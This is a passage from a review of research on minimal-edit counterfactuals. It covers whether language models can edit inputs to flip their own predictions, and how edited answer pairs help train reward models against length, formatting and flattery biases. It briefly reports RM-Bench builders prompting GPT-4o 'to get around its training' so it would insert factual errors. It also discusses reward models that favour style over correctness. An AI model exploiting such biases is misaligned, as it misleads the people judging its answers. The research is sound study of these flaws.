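| Film-review sentences | 94 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 87 | 84 | 23 | 72 |
| Income | 67 | 53 | 100 | 34 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Mathematics, earlier conversation visible | 61 | 86 | 85 | 54 |

In one mathematics problem, the weight of a box of sweets goes up in several steps to 16 pounds. A Llama model was asked to edit the problem so that the answer became 25, and it raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the edited problem is 22, but the model answered 26. The last row of the table suggests that the models often repeat the target number when it is still in their context. The task is also harder than the others, because only one number counts as success and the prompt asked for the answer without working.

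These experiments can show that an edit works, but not that it is the smallest one that would. Nobody can search every possible rewording of a review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using inputs with only two to four features, such as a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked each model for its prediction on every combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and so had a complete map of its decision boundary. They then measured how far an edit overshot:

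excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x is the original, x′ the model's edit and x* the nearest input that gets the other answer. The distance d averages the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range. Adding one bedroom, where houses have one to five, moves a house by ¼ ÷ 4 = 0.06.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for an edit that would change the answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks. But its edits were larger than necessary, by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the data. When asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, o3 overshot by at most 0.02, but only about 40% of its edits changed the answer. The same change in instructions lowered success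 on the income task from 97% to 36% across the seven models. No model found the smallest successful edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

The models can therefore move an input in the right direction but not by the right amount. This also helps explain the high success rates on film reviews. Changing "dull" to "engaging" takes a review well past the boundary between negative and positive, so a model can succeed without being able to locate it.

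Mayne and colleagues checked several other explanations. Shifts in the boundary due to prompt wording don't seem to explain most of Llama 3.3's failures on income, since 91.4% of its failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings they tried. Trouble with the distance measure can't explain o3's results, since o3 picked the nearest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials. In 30 samples of reasoning by a DeepSeek-R1 model, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the edited input, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and those predictions were often wrong.

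## Minimal-edit pairs in training reward models and chat models

Developers train chat models partly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The label here is a preference between two texts, but a model can still predict it from the wrong features, just as a sentiment classifier can rely on the word "horror".

### How length and format earn reward

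A reward model is a language model adapted to give an answer a single score. It stands in for human judges while a chat model trains, and the chat model's weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If people chose answer y_c over answer y_r for a prompt x, the reward model R trains on the loss

−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever the reason. Two answers written separately differ in accuracy, length, layout and tone. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, scoring longer answers higher lowers the loss.

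Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data behind four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) in other answers. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices.

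Counterfactual revision was meant to solve the same problem. Here, the edit would change an answer's quality but keep its length and layout roughly the same. Unlike the word "horror", though, a list can make an answer easier to use. People preferred the more structured rewrites about as often as the reward models scored them higher, so removing all reward for structure would also be a mistake.

### Setting style against correctness

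*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors. In one example, the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered one reward model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted factual errors into it, using a prompt designed to get around its training. People checked both versions. For the mathematics and code problems, GPT-4o answered each one several times, and the builders kept one right and one wrong answer. Because neither answer is an edit of the other, the two can differ in much more than the error.

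Every answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the three "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style; in the three "normal" ones, the styles match; and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A model that always picked the more elaborate style would score 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

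The best model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. It responded to correctness, but style outweighed correctness in just over half of the hard comparisons. SOLAR had the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. A high score on the hard comparisons can therefore come from a bias towards plain answers, so it needs to be read alongside the easy score.

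It is less clear how well these scores predict the performance of chat models trained with the reward models. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of four reward models with the results of the chat models trained with them on mathematics, code and safety tasks, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07).

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

An editor asked to change one feature often changes others. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos in almost any text it rewrites. If a reward model scores the rewrite higher, the cause could be the intended change or the better spelling.

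Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original feature. They compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out. To test the method, they chose a feature that should have no effect on reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One review came out like this:

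| Version | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both. Over the whole set of reviews, as Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

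The proof that this works assumes that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction, and that their effect on the reward adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, an editor may lengthen an answer to make it more formal and shorten it to make it less formal, and the difference in length would then remain in the comparison.

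On real reward models, rewriting answers twice gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than comparing the average rewards of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from how people measured it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite and found a moderate bias, with models favouring the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs and the more structured one in 89.5%.

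### Revising the rejected answer

Minimal edits can also produce the training pairs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CLAIR, in which the chat model being trained answers a prompt and a stronger model improves that answer while changing as little as possible. The original is then used as the rejected answer and the revision as the preferred one.

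In one example of a CLAIR pair, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama-3-8B-Instruct counted two at one point. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, probably because its instructions asked for more engaging answers as well as clearer and more correct ones. The edits were not especially small. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two separate answers by Llama.

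D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained a Llama chat model directly on each, without a separate reward model. The usual method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where r is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability before training. This loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor. Their method, APO-zero, uses the loss −σ(r_preferred) + σ(r_rejected), which pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down.

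The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, over 18 checkpoints of each training run. MixEval-Hard is a collection of difficult questions with known answers, and the two figures are for its June and August 2024 versions.

| Preferred answer / rejected answer | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision / Llama's answer (CLAIR) | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 |
| Better / worse of two Llama answers | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 |
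| Better / worse of two answers by other models | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer / Llama's answer | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 |

With DPO, revised pairs were no better than ordinary pairs of Llama's answers on the August version and worse on the June version. They did better than ordinary pairs on both versions with APO-zero and, by smaller margins, with KTO-pair. Ordinary pairs did best with a variant of APO-zero called APO-down, which gave average gains of 1.6 and 3.1 points. When each set is trained with its best method, CLAIR's advantage is about 1.3 points on both versions.

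The paper's headline result is larger, a gain of 7.65 points that closes 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. It comes from the best of the 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the same test. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, training on ordinary pairs raised the score by up to 7.6 points and training on CLAIR pairs by 5.1.

*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using about 700,000 conversations to train a family of chat models, and applying CLAIR to the preferred answers for the instruction-following prompts among them. CLAIR was one step among many, so the models' results can't show how much it contributed.

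### Changing one quality at a time

CLAIR's editor may improve several things in one revision. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called Crome on narrower edits. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

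These pairs teach the reward model what should change its score. To teach it what shouldn't, the researchers add "neutral" pairs, which they label as ties. One option was to rewrite an answer's style and keep its content, but such rewrites tend to alter the content as well. Their main method leaves the answers as they are and puts them under an unrelated question. Two answers about vaccines, one longer than the other, might appear under a question about baking bread. Neither helps, so neither should score higher. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

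−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ = 0. A model could also satisfy this loss by recognising off-topic answers and giving them all the same score, without becoming less sensitive to length in relevant ones.

The originals come from UltraFeedback, a large public set of preference pairs. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model was unsure or wrong about. The table shows results for models built on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly. It gives their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two answers. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs by matching questions with answers to other questions.

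| RewardBench category | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Nearly all of the gain came from safety and reasoning, and Crome scored lower than RRM on Chat-Hard in three of the six combinations. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs.

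reWordBench rephrases or decorates the RewardBench examples without changing which answer is better. Crome beat RRM on 21 of its 23 kinds of change, but it still lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy, compared with 21.5% for RRM. All versions with neutral pairs did better than one trained on quality edits alone.

The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers from a chat model. GPT-4 favoured Crome's pick over RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest. Language-model judges have their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. But Crome's picks were also more often correct on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, so its advantage does not depend only on GPT-4's judgements.

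### Artifacts from the editor

In every CLAIR pair, the preferred answer contains GPT-4 Turbo's wording and the rejected one doesn't, so a model could learn to imitate that wording instead of the improvements. The last row of the CLAIR table is a partial check. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers there too, but training on them mostly made Llama worse, so its style alone can't explain CLAIR's gains. The revisions may still have their own habits, such as added enthusiasm. Models trained on them with APO-zero wrote answers about 500 characters longer, but training on ordinary pairs of Llama's answers increased length by nearly as much.

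Crome is partly protected against this problem because an edited answer wins when the editor has improved it and loses when the editor has made it worse. If both kinds are equally common, the editor's style stops predicting the label, just as "horror" did in the film reviews. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open model, Gemma 3 27B, as the editor, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Both editors come from Google, so their edits may have some features in common.

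Another way to avoid the editor's artifacts is to keep the edits out of the training pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the preferred answer, then measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. Pairs whose lead changes more count less in training. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where style and correctness conflict, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on Qwen3 4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3 8B, with almost no change on the easy comparisons. The smaller model's 50.0% is still no better than guessing.

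### Too few kinds of edit

Joshi and He had argued that revisions fail when editors change too few of the features that matter. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Joshi and colleagues responded that edits can still work if they target a known bias. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained reward models on the edited pairs. The share of cases in which the models disagreed with most people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

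The added feature always appears in the losing answer, so training can teach the model to penalise the feature instead of rewarding it. The one-way revisions of sexist posts had a similar fault. Before training, the models favoured neither structure nor flattery more than people did, so there was no excess to correct. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, which shows that an overall score can fail to reveal such errors.

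Targeted edits also correct only the biases someone has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's choices, and tests each reason by adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In 50 pairs scored by one reward model, this method found six suspicious features, including padding, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking margins of uncertainty. GPT-4o then added these features to rejected answers to make new training pairs.

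Unlike the Crome experiments, this study includes a control with the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on two tests of whether superficial features mislead a reward model.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before / ordinary pairs / edited pairs | JudgeBiasBench: before / ordinary pairs / edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 |
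| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, they produced less than a third of the improvement for the first two models, so the edits contributed more there. The strongest model gained about a point or less on either test. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a more general test, changed by less than two points for all three models.

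These results support using edits to target particular faults in fairly small reward models, but they don't show how much the variety of edits matters. A more direct test would repeat Joshi and He's experiment by training on edits of one feature and measuring the effect on the others.
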